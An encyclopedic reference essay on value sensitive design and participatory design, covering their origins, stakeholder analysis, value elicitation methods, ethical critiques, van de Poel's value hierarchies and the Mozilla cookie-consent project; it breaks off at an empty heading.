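# Value sensitive design and participatory design: methods for building human values into technology, and how well they have worked

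## What the two traditions are and how to judge them

Value sensitive design (VSD) and participatory design (PD) are two approaches to making technology, most often computer systems, that consider what the people affected by it care about. VSD began with Batya Friedman, an American researcher on computing and human values. Since the 1990s, she and her colleagues have looked for ways to account for those values throughout technical design. PD began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian trade unions and a few sympathetic computer scientists set out to involve workers in designing the systems they would have to use. PD has since been used in hospital wards, and VSD has been applied to heart implants, wind farms and tools for people who build machine-learning systems.

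### Why design is not neutral

Both traditions rest on the claim that whoever designs a tool makes some values easier to serve and others harder. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, compare two versions of a video link that lets colleagues in separate offices see who is at their desk. One shows a sharp picture, so everybody knows who is in and what they are doing. The other blurs the picture, so colleagues learn less and the person at the desk keeps more privacy. The engineer who chose the blur has settled much of the privacy question, even if the users have no view about it. Friedman (2020), in *VSD and Drones*, describes technologies more generally by what they make easy, what they make hard but doable, and what they make impossible.

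In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2009) argues that an artefact has a value (or disvalue) built in if it tends to promote or harm that value across its central uses, the ones that keep it in production. He is replying to the usual objection that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad. His example is a hammer, which can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone, and has no single effect in all of these uses. Brey argues that a built-in value doesn't require an effect in every use. A petrol car can serve as a barricade or a museum piece, but people go on making cars because they drive them, and nearly all driving burns fuel, makes noise and pollutes. Similarly, software that carries spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, whatever else its owner does with it.

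Brey's claim is weaker than it first sounds. He means a tendency, which an owner can sometimes overcome with extra equipment and which depends on the setting. A low bridge stops tall vehicles anywhere, but it shuts out one racial group only where the buses are too tall to pass and most of that group travels by bus. The weaker claim seems right, but it leaves designers with more to prove, because "this design supports privacy" becomes a prediction about typical users in typical places that can turn out to be wrong.

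VSD allows for this with what Friedman and Hendry call an interactional stance, which holds that people shape their tools and the tools in turn shape people's lives and societies. They retell the case of a newspaper whose new computer system let editors open reporters' unfinished drafts without asking or telling them. This gave the editors more control, but once the reporters found out, some took part of it back by keeping their drafts in obscurely named files.

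PD's founders put more weight on the technology. In *Designing Democracy*, a history of the Nordic unions' computer projects, Lundin (2011) finds that the founders were "soft" technological determinists, who held that existing machinery mostly expressed corporate interests and largely fixed the conditions of work. That belief explains why some of them later tried to design their own machinery in the UTOPIA project of the 1980s.

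### The basic terms

A value, in VSD, is what people consider important in life, with a focus on ethics and morality. Friedman's first definition, in 1997, was narrower. It covered human welfare and justice and expressly excluded preferences such as tea over soda. The current definition is broader, and Friedman and Hendry leave each project to choose the moral theory that guides it. One researcher has used care ethics to think about robots in health care, and another has used just war theory. Some philosophers complain that the definition specifies too little, while other critics suspect that it rests on the assumption that everybody shares the same values. Friedman and Hendry answer that moral philosophers will not settle their disagreements soon and that designers have to make progress in the meantime. That is probably the only possible answer for a working team, but it means that two teams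 can follow the same method and start from different ethics.

Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. With an electronic medical record, doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders, and patients, who may never see the screen, are indirect ones. The terms describe roles, so one person can be both. A police officer who drives a patrol car with a camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, and an indirect one when a colleague's camera films her on an evening walk.

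A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, in a design harms another. At the newspaper, reporters wanted to keep rough drafts to themselves, while editors wanted to know what was coming. A single person can also have conflicting values, such as a phone owner who wants friends to be able to reach her but also wants an undisturbed afternoon.

Work in VSD consists of three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations analyse the values and stakeholders at issue. Empirical investigations study people, with interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. Technical investigations look at the technology itself, either to find out how an existing system helps or hinders a value or to build a new system that supports a value.

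An early project shows how the three kinds of investigation fit together. In 1999 Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues began three years of work on cookies, the small files with which websites recognise visitors and can track them. For the conceptual part, they analysed informed consent. Being "informed" requires disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" requires voluntariness, competence and agreement. For the technical part, they analysed existing browsers and then built new mechanisms for asking consent. An empirical evaluation of those mechanisms led them to refine the concept. Friedman and Hendry say that a project may begin with any of the three and should return to each, and that some critics were wrong to think VSD requires a conceptual start.

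### Two origins

In the late 1960s, local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began asking the national office about the numerically controlled machines arriving in their factories. Neither the branches nor the office was sure how the machines would affect the work. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes what followed; Elgsaas sat on the steering committee of the resulting research project. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to resist systems that treated humans as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. The project began in January 1971 under Kristen Nygaard, co-designer of the programming language Simula, and worked with union branches at four firms until 1973. Unions and employers began making agreements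 on data systems in 1974, and Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 included a clause on such systems. Swedish researchers and unions started a sister project, DEMOS, in 1975, and Danish ones started another, DUE, in 1977. This union-based form of PD is called the collective resource approach, in which workers build their own expertise and bargain over technology. Ehn, one of the DEMOS researchers, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the researchers deliberately took the workers' side and rejected the idea that conflicts at work come from misunderstandings that good analysis can resolve.

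VSD began in the United States in the early 1990s, when personal computers, the internet and then the web were bringing computing from universities and large firms into ordinary homes. In 1992 Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn published an analysis of human agency and responsible computer system design. In 1996 Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published a paper that sorted bias in computer systems by origin: prejudice that exists in society before the system, technical constraints, and a mismatch that emerges only in use. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, still find that scheme useful for machine learning, where they see most researchers attending only to the first kind. The term "value-sensitive design" also first appeared in 1996, in a magazine article by Friedman. An edited volume followed in 1997, and in 1999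 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a laboratory for the approach at the University of Washington. According to Friedman and Hendry, computer ethicists and social scientists had analysed technology well but gave engineers little guidance, while PD did give guidance, but for workplaces in countries with strong unions and laws on co-determination. VSD was meant to fill this gap by applying to any value and any technology, in or out of work.

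The wider scope left VSD without a body like the union that could take up a Norwegian metalworker's objections to a design. Friedman and Hendry write that settling value tensions is ultimately the designer's responsibility. PD also came to rely more on the designer, according to *User Participation* by the Norwegian PD researchers Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994). They recall three reasons that earlier writers had given for involving users: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives people realistic expectations and lowers their resistance, and it gives them a right to take part in decisions about their work. Any employer can accept the first two, but the third is political. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that from the mid-1980s researchers increasingly left this third reason to the conscience of the individual developer, which they describe as a move from politics to ethics.

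### Related traditions

Several neighbouring approaches share methods or assumptions with these two.

- User-centred design, the common approach in the software industry when VSD began, fits a product to the people who operate it and has little to say about those it affects from a distance.
- Contextual design, which Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt developed in the 1990s, sends designers to watch and question people at their actual work and derives the design from what they find.
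- Values in design, associated with Nissenbaum and the game designer Mary Flanagan, studies how values come to be embedded in software and games and how designers can choose them on purpose.
- Design for values, the school around Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel at Delft University of Technology, brings moral philosophy into engineering at large, including projects such as wastewater treatment.

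### Four tests of a transferable practice

Engineers in another firm or country will want to know which parts of all this they could pick up and use. A transferable practice, in the sense used from here on, passes four tests:

1. Outsiders can follow it. People who have never met the inventors can carry out the procedure from a written description.
2. Different teams get similar results. Two competent teams with the same problem arrive at roughly the same stakeholders, requirements or design decisions.
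3. Observers can measure its effects, which means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without it.
4. People use it without its inventors, in projects that the inventors neither run nor advise.

These tests are this reference's own, and parts of both traditions are at odds with them. Friedman and Hendry do name transferability as an aim, but chiefly in the sense that the approach should carry over from one situation to the next. Around 2000 they decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or population, so that blind spots would show. Even if a method applies to many subjects, two teams using it can still reach different answers. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017), Friedman, Hendry and Borning expect an expert to use a method differently from a novice. They ask users to be faithful to VSD theory, but by this they mean real engagement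 with the theory rather than easily recognisable conformance, which leaves an outsider little to check.

The two traditions started from quite different ideas of what counts as a result. Friedman and Hendry chose to argue through "proof-of-concept" projects, which use a working artefact to show sceptics that it can be done. Such an artefact does not show whether the same engineers would have built something worse without VSD. Elgsaas and Hegna report that the Norwegian metalworkers' project defined its results as actions by the union aimed at gaining more influence over data systems, and considered research reports useful only to the extent that they led to such actions. An observer can at least count actions, though tracing them back to the project is harder.

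Web accessibility standards set a minimum ratio between the brightness of text and its background so that people with weak sight can read a page. An outsider can apply this rule, two testers get the same number, and a reading trial can show whether it helps. Norway's Working Environment Act instead requires that workers and their representatives receive information and training about planning and control systems and take part in designing them. It specifies who takes part but not what they do or what the result must be, so two firms could comply fully and install opposite systems.

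The second rule is a process, and it still has value even though it fails the tests. A right to take part may matter more to a worker than any checklist. But an engineer elsewhere cannot reuse the rule without the law and the union that give it force. Even in Norway, the right to take part did not guarantee that taking part had any effect. Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that if an organisation is unwilling to carry out what the participants designed, the project becomes a nice experiment for them and its democratic ideals become an illusion.

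The unions wanted collective agency, which is a group's ability to make shared decisions and carry them out, including decisions to change or stop a technology. It differs from individual autonomy, which is a person's ability to decide, plan and act towards their own goals. Every member of a group can have some autonomy even if the group decides nothing together. The newspaper reporters who hid their drafts each regained a little privacy, but they still had no say over whether editors should have access at all.

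Ehn makes a similar distinction, drawing on the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard, who in 1961 described the "workers' collective", the unwritten norms by which workmates protect one another from management. Such a collective can shield a worker from pressure, but Ehn argues that it has no formal power to change how the workplace runs and, because it only reacts to management, cannot form and carry out its own strategy. A trade union can, although Ehn concedes that its central decisions may be made far from the shop floor and that skilled and unskilled workers, or men and women, may want different things from it.

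## Deciding who is affected and what they value

Unlike a trade union, which starts with a list of members, a VSD team has to decide whose values to consider. Anyone it overlooks at this stage is unlikely to influence the design.

### Listing the people affected

Friedman and colleagues advise a team to draft this list at its desks and then correct it by talking to people. Their advice amounts to roughly this procedure:

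1. List the people who will use the system, by role.
2. Add the groups it will affect without their using it, as many as the team can think of.
3. Define each group clearly enough to place awkward cases, such as a city planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and also lives in the city.
4. Decide which groups to include and write down the reasons, including the reasons for leaving a group out. Indirect stakeholders take priority if the system affects them strongly, especially where there is a moral issue, or if they form a large group that it affects somewhat.
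5. For each group, write down the possible benefits and harms to individuals, society and the environment.

In one project, a camera filmed a public plaza and large screens showed the live view to university staff in inside offices. The staff were the direct stakeholders, and the view may have benefited them physiologically. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, and they, especially the women, stood to lose some privacy and security. An engineer who listed only the users would have missed this harm. In another project, on a phone app for bus passengers, identifying stakeholders in the same way showed that the drivers were an important group.

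An outsider could follow most of these steps from the written description. Step 4 is harder to reproduce, because two teams can easily disagree about who is "strongly" affected. Friedman and colleagues themselves say that VSD needs better methods for setting some indirect stakeholders aside. Cociancig and Heuer (2026) report in their review, *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers who apply VSD to AI rarely explain how they did their stakeholder analysis.

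Drafting the list at a desk is also risky. Jongsma and Jongepier (2020), in *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*, warn that a team without solid fieldwork may miss less visible people and reinforce a local hierarchy it never noticed. In one project they discuss, on vaccine supplies for rural clinics, the researchers identified six values, chose to focus on respect and accountability, and went straight on to design a way for clinics to report shortages. Local organisations then pointed out that one answer option, "I don't know", had a very negative connotation in the local language. The option might have embarrassed the people who had to use the system, even though the system was meant to show respect.

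Even a complete list of those affected does little for people who can't speak freely. Friedman and colleagues give the example of assembly-line workers with little control over a system's design or use. They say a team should let such people contribute at as little risk as possible, or find advocates for those who cannot take part. They also suggest that a project's publicly stated values can help justify including less powerful people. Such values are much weaker backing than the Norwegian metalworkers had from their union.

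### Four ways to elicit values

Some values follow directly from the list of harms and benefits. If the harm is an invasion of privacy, the value is privacy. Others are less obvious. A robot's companionship bears on psychological welfare, but also on accountability, identity and whether the robot counts as a moral person. VSD researchers have developed several methods to check and extend these guesses.

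A value scenario is a short story that imagines how a technology, which may not exist yet, affects a set of stakeholders once many people have used it for a long time. In 2010 Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly twenty of these stories about phones for parents and teenagers. Friedman and colleagues reprint one in which PhoneTracker, an invented app, lets parents secretly read a child's messages and switch on the phone's microphone. Paul, a widower, is appalled when a colleague uses it on her daughter. She tells him that any parent who doesn't use it is negligent, and he eventually installs it on his 14-year-old son's phone. He also learns a good deal about his son's best friend. Then the son catches him, and the two are never as close again.

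The story identifies a tension between safety and trust, two more groups of stakeholders (the friend and the friend's parents), and a possible change in what people expect of a good parent. But the writers imagined all of this, and a writer who liked the app could have written a story in which Paul prevents an overdose.

Stakeholders can write the scenarios instead. Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, police officers, service providers and others for stories about how a phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man would use it to record police harassment. A young woman would hold a phone to her ear while hitchhiking to deter dangerous drivers. Another man thought phones kept nobody safe, because a person who called the police might be beaten up later for snitching. Without these stories, a designer would probably have thought of an emergency button but might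 not have understood why someone would be afraid to use it.

In a value-oriented interview, the researcher presents a feature or a hypothetical situation, asks whether it is "all right or not all right", and then asks why. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who dislikes a video system in her home. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why, she says it is not their business. Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", since people hold many concepts they cannot easily describe. An interviewer can also vary one feature at a time, for example by asking how comfortable someone would be with a search of public records by state, by neighbourhood, by home address and by full name.

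Researchers sort the answers in the interview transcripts with a coding manual that gives each category a label, a definition and sample answers. The manual for the plaza study was 36 pages long. These manuals are probably the most transferable product of this stage, because a second researcher can apply one to the same answers and compare results.

With value sketches, researchers ask participants to make a drawing instead of answering an interview question. In a study of web browsers, one participant drew a secure connection as the encryption of information as it crosses the web, and another drew it as a box around a particular place. Both might have told an interviewer that they wanted "security", but their sketches and explanations show that they meant different things by it.

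Envisioning Cards are a set of 32 cards grouped under stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Each card has a title and a picture on one side, and a theme and a short design exercise on the other. A team starts with a design idea and ends with revisions or a list of worries. The cards need little preparation, and professionals have used them in a workshop on persuasion profiling. But groups can use the same card differently, so the results of two workshops are hard to compare.

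### A list of values, or values found in the field

A team can also start from a list of values. Friedman and Kahn's list, as Cociancig and Heuer give it, covers privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, property, freedom from bias, usability for everyone, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. Friedman and her co-authors later added courtesy. Friedman and colleagues find such a list useful in practice, particularly in firms where nobody is used to discussing values, because it gets people started and makes the subject look legitimate. They admit that the list is incomplete and that a team may neglect values that are not on it.

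In 2009 Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued for discovering values in the field. Their complaint, as Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann summarise it in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), is that people with a ready-made list of values tend to project it onto the case in front of them. For example, Jongsma and Jongepier report that people in Bangladesh often share a phone with partners and children, partly to save money and partly by custom. A designer who ticks "privacy" and assumes one owner per phone will protect the wrong thing. But fieldwork can also miss values, since people may not mention one that they have never seen under threat. It may be best to do the fieldwork first and then use the list to look for omissions.

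The list also raised the question of whether its values hold everywhere. Cociancig and Heuer trace three positions. In the early 2000s, Friedman and Kahn were vaguely open to the idea of universal values. Friedman and her co-authors later said firmly that some values are universal, and a 2013 chapter still supported this with psychological and anthropological data. Alan Borning, who co-wrote that chapter, and Michael Muller had argued in 2012 that VSD did not need to take a position, and that researchers should put any list of values in context. By 2019, Friedman and Hendry wrote that VSD "does not articulate a definitive answer".

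This retreat probably weakens VSD little. *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, a study of the public debate over shale gas, finds that agreement on values can be a "fake consensus" that hides conflict over the norms people derive from them. Even if everyone valued privacy, a family sharing one phone would need a different design from a teenager with her own.

Borning and Muller's second complaint, which is easier to act on, was that VSD researchers often wrote in a disembodied voice, and so claimed more authority and impartiality than they had. Friedman and colleagues now advise teams to describe themselves. They quote a project on the Rwanda tribunal, whose researchers stated where they came from, what experience they had, and that they were independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. They also advise teams to separate their own values from those the project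 has promised to support. The designers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, tended to favour environmental protection, but the project had committed to treating economic development even-handedly, and it held periodic design reviews to keep that commitment.

### From what people value to what should be built

Suppose a team interviews everyone with a stake in PhoneTracker, and nearly all the parents say that a good parent keeps a close watch. The team has learned what these parents believe, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build the app. To get from the interviews to a design, the team must also decide which of the things people value deserve support, and how much each one counts.

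The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD supplies no moral premise. Without one, she wrote, it cannot tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" and has no basis for ranking values that conflict. If designers infer what a design should support solely from what interviewees value, they commit what this literature calls the naturalistic fallacy, drawing an "ought" from an "is". Proving that everyone holds a value would not help, because that is also a fact about what people value. A company that polls the public on how an AI model should behave faces the same problem. Manders-Huits also objected that VSD has no precise method for identifying stakeholders, which makes the problem worse because different interviewees could produce different values.

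Friedman, Kahn and Borning had already accepted that "is" does not imply "ought", and they added that values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. But interests and desires are also facts about people, so appealing to them does not show how to get from "is" to "ought".

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, reply that designers should add an explicit ethical theory. They consider grand principles, such as maximising utility, too abstract to settle particular cases. They also reject reasoning purely from one case to the next, because any comparison of cases relies on an unstated norm. They prefer a "mid-level" theory, a small set of principles such as respect for autonomy, each of which holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. Designers then specify who must do what, when and to whom under each principle.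 For PhoneTracker, respect for autonomy might become a rule that parents may not listen to a teenager's phone without telling him. Utilitarians and Kantians could both accept such principles, which is useful in a team whose members disagree about the underlying moral theory.

This supplies the missing premise and forces a team to state it, but teams can still reach different answers. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people specify and balance the same principles very differently. Another team could start from respect for autonomy, decide that a parent's duty to protect a 14-year-old is stronger, and approve the app. Jacobs and Huldtgren also offer three candidate theories and leave the choice to the designers. An arbitrary step therefore remains, but readers can now see it and argue with it, which is an improvement on a design that seems to follow from the interviews.

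Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, object that in many VSD projects designers or funders choose the values paternalistically, or take them from a framework they suppose to be universal. They want to replace fixed principles with a procedure in which as many interested people as possible debate the values, examine one another's reasons and agree on a ranking. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges welfare by what people are actually able to do and be, and leaves the choice and ranking of values to public reasoning. Their case is a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and a remote village in the Peruvian Amazon.

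A ranking that survives open debate is a better guide to design than a tally of first reactions. The premise is now that people should live with technology whose aims they could accept after a fair discussion, and many people would grant that. But a fair discussion depends on who takes part, and Cenci and Cawthorne complain that VSD projects identify stakeholders poorly. A group can also deliberate carefully and still agree to something that harms outsiders. Preventing this requires a limit that the group didn't vote for, and setting that limit again requires a substantive moral theory. The drone example provides no evidence for or against the approach, because Cenci and Cawthorne use it only to introduce a theoretical argument.

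VSD's defenders also answer that its openness to many theories is a strength. According to Cociancig and Heuer, Friedman and Hendry see it as adaptability, and the robot project based on care ethics shows that a researcher can use it. In *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, Umbrello makes a similar case against two critics who wanted to replace VSD with a method based on virtues, arguing that designers can combine the two.

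This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that VSD excludes serious ethics, but it doesn't answer Manders-Huits, because a method that works with every ethical theory gives no reason to prefer one. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, rate VSD's normative orientation as weak for much the same reason: it presents values for the designer to consider without requiring any of them. Manders-Huits's objection seems right, and it shows that a team can't decide what to build using VSD alone. But the team still needs to know whom a design would hurt, and stakeholder analysis and interviews can help it find out.

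### Does ethical theory change what people notice?

Bednar and Spiekermann tested the use of explicit theories with 71 master's students in information systems in Vienna. In 2017, 24 of them worked on an imaginary smart teddy bear and 12 on an imaginary app for bicycle couriers. A year later 35 others, nearly all in pairs, worked on a telemedicine platform that a real start-up was planning. All of them first heard about six hours of lectures on innovation management and drew up a technology roadmap, which is a conventional plan of a product's features over several years. After another six hours on ethics, they went back to the product with three prompts, always in the same order:

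- **Utilitarianism:** what consequences, good and bad, would widespread use have for direct and indirect stakeholders?
- **Virtue ethics:** what would it do to their character?
- **Deontology (the ethics of duty):** which of your personal maxims, ones you would want as universal laws, would it foster or harm?

The students named a value for each effect they described. Of the 1,264 ideas that concerned values or virtues, 583 came from the utilitarian prompt, 386 from virtue ethics and 295 from deontology. Two thirds of the virtue-ethics ideas were about virtues, such as the courage a child might lose with a digital companion always at hand. Deontology produced the largest share of values that are good in themselves, including equality and freedom, but more than half the participants also raised privacy under it, which many had already named. About half of all the ideas concerned individuals,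 and only about a tenth concerned society. Bednar and Spiekermann report that environmental values were almost absent, although a quarter of those working on the bear and the courier app mentioned environmental protection under the utilitarian prompt.

Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, compares these results with the roadmaps. The ethical prompts yielded about 18 value ideas per participant or team, compared with 5 for the roadmaps, and about ten harmful effects, compared with none. The study's design does not justify crediting the theories with the whole difference, because participants were asked for harms only in the ethical analyses, which they did after six more hours of teaching. A fairer test would have compared the theories with a plain request to list harms and benefits, or with Friedman and Kahn's list.

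A simpler step, listing stakeholders first, may lead designers to consider more of them. The telemedicine students had to make such a list before they drew their roadmaps, in which they mentioned about four stakeholders on average, compared with about one and a half the year before. Bednar thinks the listing may explain the increase, but the product and the way students entered their ideas had also changed.

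After each stage, the students also said whether they would invest in the product. All 18 telemedicine teams had found potential harms, 16 of them under all three theories. Yet after each ethical analysis, before considering any improvements, between 11 and 13 teams said they would invest, and 15 said they would invest in the final, improved design. One team recorded eleven harms and eight benefits under virtue ethics and recommended investing because of the benefits. Others set their analysis aside and wrote about a revolution in health care. Bednar concludes that participants largely ignored their own critical points.

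That conclusion fits the telemedicine platform better than the other two products. For those two, the share of students willing to invest fell from around nine in ten after the roadmap to between five and six in ten at the end. In 2021 another 31 students analysed the courier app, each using a single theory, and the number willing to invest fell from 21 before the analysis to 10 afterwards. Bednar suspects that the start-up's chief executive won over the telemedicine students by presenting the platform to them in person. If so, that presentation influenced them more than three ethical analyses did, which is worrying for any firm that hopes to rely on such analyses.

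About nine in ten of the 2021 students were willing to invest in the courier app if their own improvements were added. The improvements may have been real remedies, or the students may have just trusted their own ideas. Nobody built the improved app, and no courier or customer took part in the study.

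## Turning a value into a requirement that can be checked

The Vienna students finished with long lists of values and harms, but an engineer can't build "courage" or test a courier app for "equality" without first turning these values into requirements that a finished product can meet or fail. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, quote the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who calls this translation "the truly difficult part of ethics" and complains that people keep putting it off. VSD's claim to be engineering depends on this step more than on any other. A team that translates a value badly can measure everything correctly and still build a product that doesn't serve that value.

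### Values, norms and requirements

The best-known tool for this is the value hierarchy, which Ibo van de Poel of the Delft school introduced in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). It is a diagram with three levels. At the top are values, which describe in general terms what is good or desirable. In the middle are norms, which describe what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular context. At the bottom are design requirements, which are specific enough to guide the people who build the product.

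Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, give an example that starts with the value of privacy. In a certain setting, the people affected might take privacy to mean that individuals consent to the processing of their data, that the data stay confidential, and that individuals can have them erased. Engineers could then turn the consent norm into a requirement for an opt-in, so that no data are processed until a person actively agrees, and the confidentiality norm into a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

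A team moves down the levels by specification, adding detail from the context until a general value becomes something to build. Each item exists for the sake of the one above it, as the opt-in exists for the sake of consent and consent for the sake of privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, following van de Poel, distinguish four things that "for the sake of" can mean. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. A team can also start from an existing product and ask what each feature is for. If nobody can answer, the feature either serves a value that the team has not named or serves none.

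Norms can't be deduced from a value, nor requirements from norms. The meaning of "privacy" doesn't entail an opt-in, and someone could accept the value and reject the norm, or accept the norm and want a different feature. Van de Poel therefore gives criteria for judging each step. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be sufficient. The requirements should then add detail about where they apply, what they aim at and what someone must do to achieve it. The slides for van de Poel's lecture *Design for values* reduce these criteria to whether a product that meets the requirements would count as respecting the value.

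*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), a proposal for overseeing AI systems, uses the same phrase, "counts as", and states that the relation holds only within a context. For example, ticking a box might count as consent for a shopper who can easily go elsewhere, but hardly for an employee whose manager is waiting for the answer.

These criteria are good questions to ask, but a team needs knowledge of the subject to judge what is "appropriate" or "sufficient".

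### How much room a hen needs

Van de Poel's main example is the battery cage. Its designers originally pursued cheap eggs, and their requirements covered the number of eggs per hen and the feed needed to produce them. When animal welfare became a public concern, someone had to work out what welfare meant for the design of a cage. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, had a list of things hens need to do, and this list led to norms for the cage: enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and a perch to rest on.

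Governments then turned the norms into figures. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on one of van de Poel's lectures, gives the requirement for "enough living space" as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, with a height of at least 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and a second inspector will get the same result, so the figures work as engineering requirements.

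But 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and someone considering only the welfare of hens probably would not have chosen so small an area. Rules on farm animals usually reflect food safety, environmental effects and cost as well as welfare, so the figure is probably a compromise, although the diagram lists it under a single value. A European directive of 1999 later set 750 cm² per hen for "enriched" cages, which also have nests and perches. This was two thirds more space, although the value and the norm had not changed.

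The Delft institute's report makes a different criticism, that the diagram leaves out a level. Before choosing norms, a team has to decide what it means by welfare. A team that takes welfare to be freedom from disease and injury might accept a clean wire floor, while one that takes it to be natural behaviour will insist on litter for dust-bathing, even if litter carries more parasites. Van de Poel does discuss this step, which he calls conceptualisation. It clarifies a value in general and is mostly philosophy, whereas specification applies the value to a given product and in this case requires knowledge of hens. The report proposes giving conceptualisation its own level in the diagram, which seems sensible because a team that skips the step still adopts a conception of welfare without noticing.

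Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about hens should be designing a cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered morally but said his approach doesn't cover it. This is a serious limit, because the choice of product may do more harm or good than any requirement placed on it. A team can avoid this limit by starting from needs instead of a chosen product. In the Netherlands, Groot Koerkamp and Bos (2008) derived requirements for new kinds of housing from the needs of hens, farmers and citizens. Battery cages on the larger farms still held some 40% of Dutch laying hens, and they did not expect the cage-free systems of the time to be viable on those farms, so switching to another existing system was not enough.

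Even a requirement at the bottom of a hierarchy may not be checkable. Van de Poel's slides include a hierarchy for biofuels that divides sustainability into justice between generations, justice within a generation and care for nature. Some of the resulting requirements are easy to test, such as making the fuel from a crop people can't eat. Others, such as not worsening farmers' working conditions, would have to be broken down several more steps before an inspector could use them.

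*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method in which software engineers define each ethical goal formally, then break it into tasks and specify the conditions or events that trigger them. One of the goals concerns a patient's consent to having their vital signs measured. A formal definition can let engineers check unambiguously whether the machine asked before it measured. It is harder to formalize whether the patient understood the question, which informed consent also requires.

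### Informed consent in the Mozilla browser

Friedman and Felten's work on browser cookies predates the value hierarchy, but it is still the fullest account of a VSD team turning a value into working software. The problem was clear in 2000, when a US Federal Trade Commission report, cited in Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, found that 59% of websites collecting identifying information neither told users nor asked them. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask.

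The team based its analysis of consent partly on the Belmont Report, the American guidelines for research on human subjects. It defined the five components as follows:

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to be expected.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
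- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical capacities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** there is a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and the person can withdraw later.

In van de Poel's terms these are norms, and the team first used them as a checklist. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the two main browsers of the time, had changed over five years from 1995. Both had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for refusing them. The researchers also identified six remaining problems and proposed a remedy for each.

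The browsers gave users some information about a cookie but not its possible harms or benefits. They could warn users that a site wanted to store a cookie, but not that it wanted to use one, or why. In Internet Explorer, users had to refuse third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site they are visiting, one at a time if they didn't want them. In 1999, as in 1995, browsers accepted every cookie by default without notifying the user.

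An outsider could repeat most of this audit. Anyone who installs the browser can see the default setting, and two auditors should agree on it. They might disagree about whether a description of a cookie's harms is good enough, but they can at least use the definition of disclosure to decide what to look for.

The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green, so that people could notice the activity without stopping to deal with it. Clicking on an entry showed information about that cookie and about cookies in general, as well as controls for managing it. Users could refuse a cookie when it arrived, without searching through a settings menu.

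When the team tried the tools on users, it found that its definition had not accounted for the attention that consent requests take. If a browser prompts people about every trivial matter, they may be numb to the prompts by the time an important one appears. If the prompts become a real nuisance, people stop considering them and accept or decline by rote. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires the software to meet the other five without unduly diverting people from what they were doing.

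This is a good example of how VSD is meant to work, because a test of the software led to a correction in the philosophy. It is weaker evidence about the tools themselves. Friedman, Kahn and Borning call the project a proof of concept, and the tests were formative, meant to improve a design still in progress. Such tests can reveal a nuisance, but they don't measure how many more people understood cookies with the sidebar than without it, or whether anyone made choices they were happier with.

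In *Some Conclusions from Our Work*, the team also conceded that some remedies had become difficult or impossible because they required changes at levels the browser could no longer reach. A browser can show that a site wants to store a cookie, but only the site's operator knows how the information will be used. Full disclosure therefore required the cooperation of website operators, many of whom had little reason to give it.

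### Consent at mass scale

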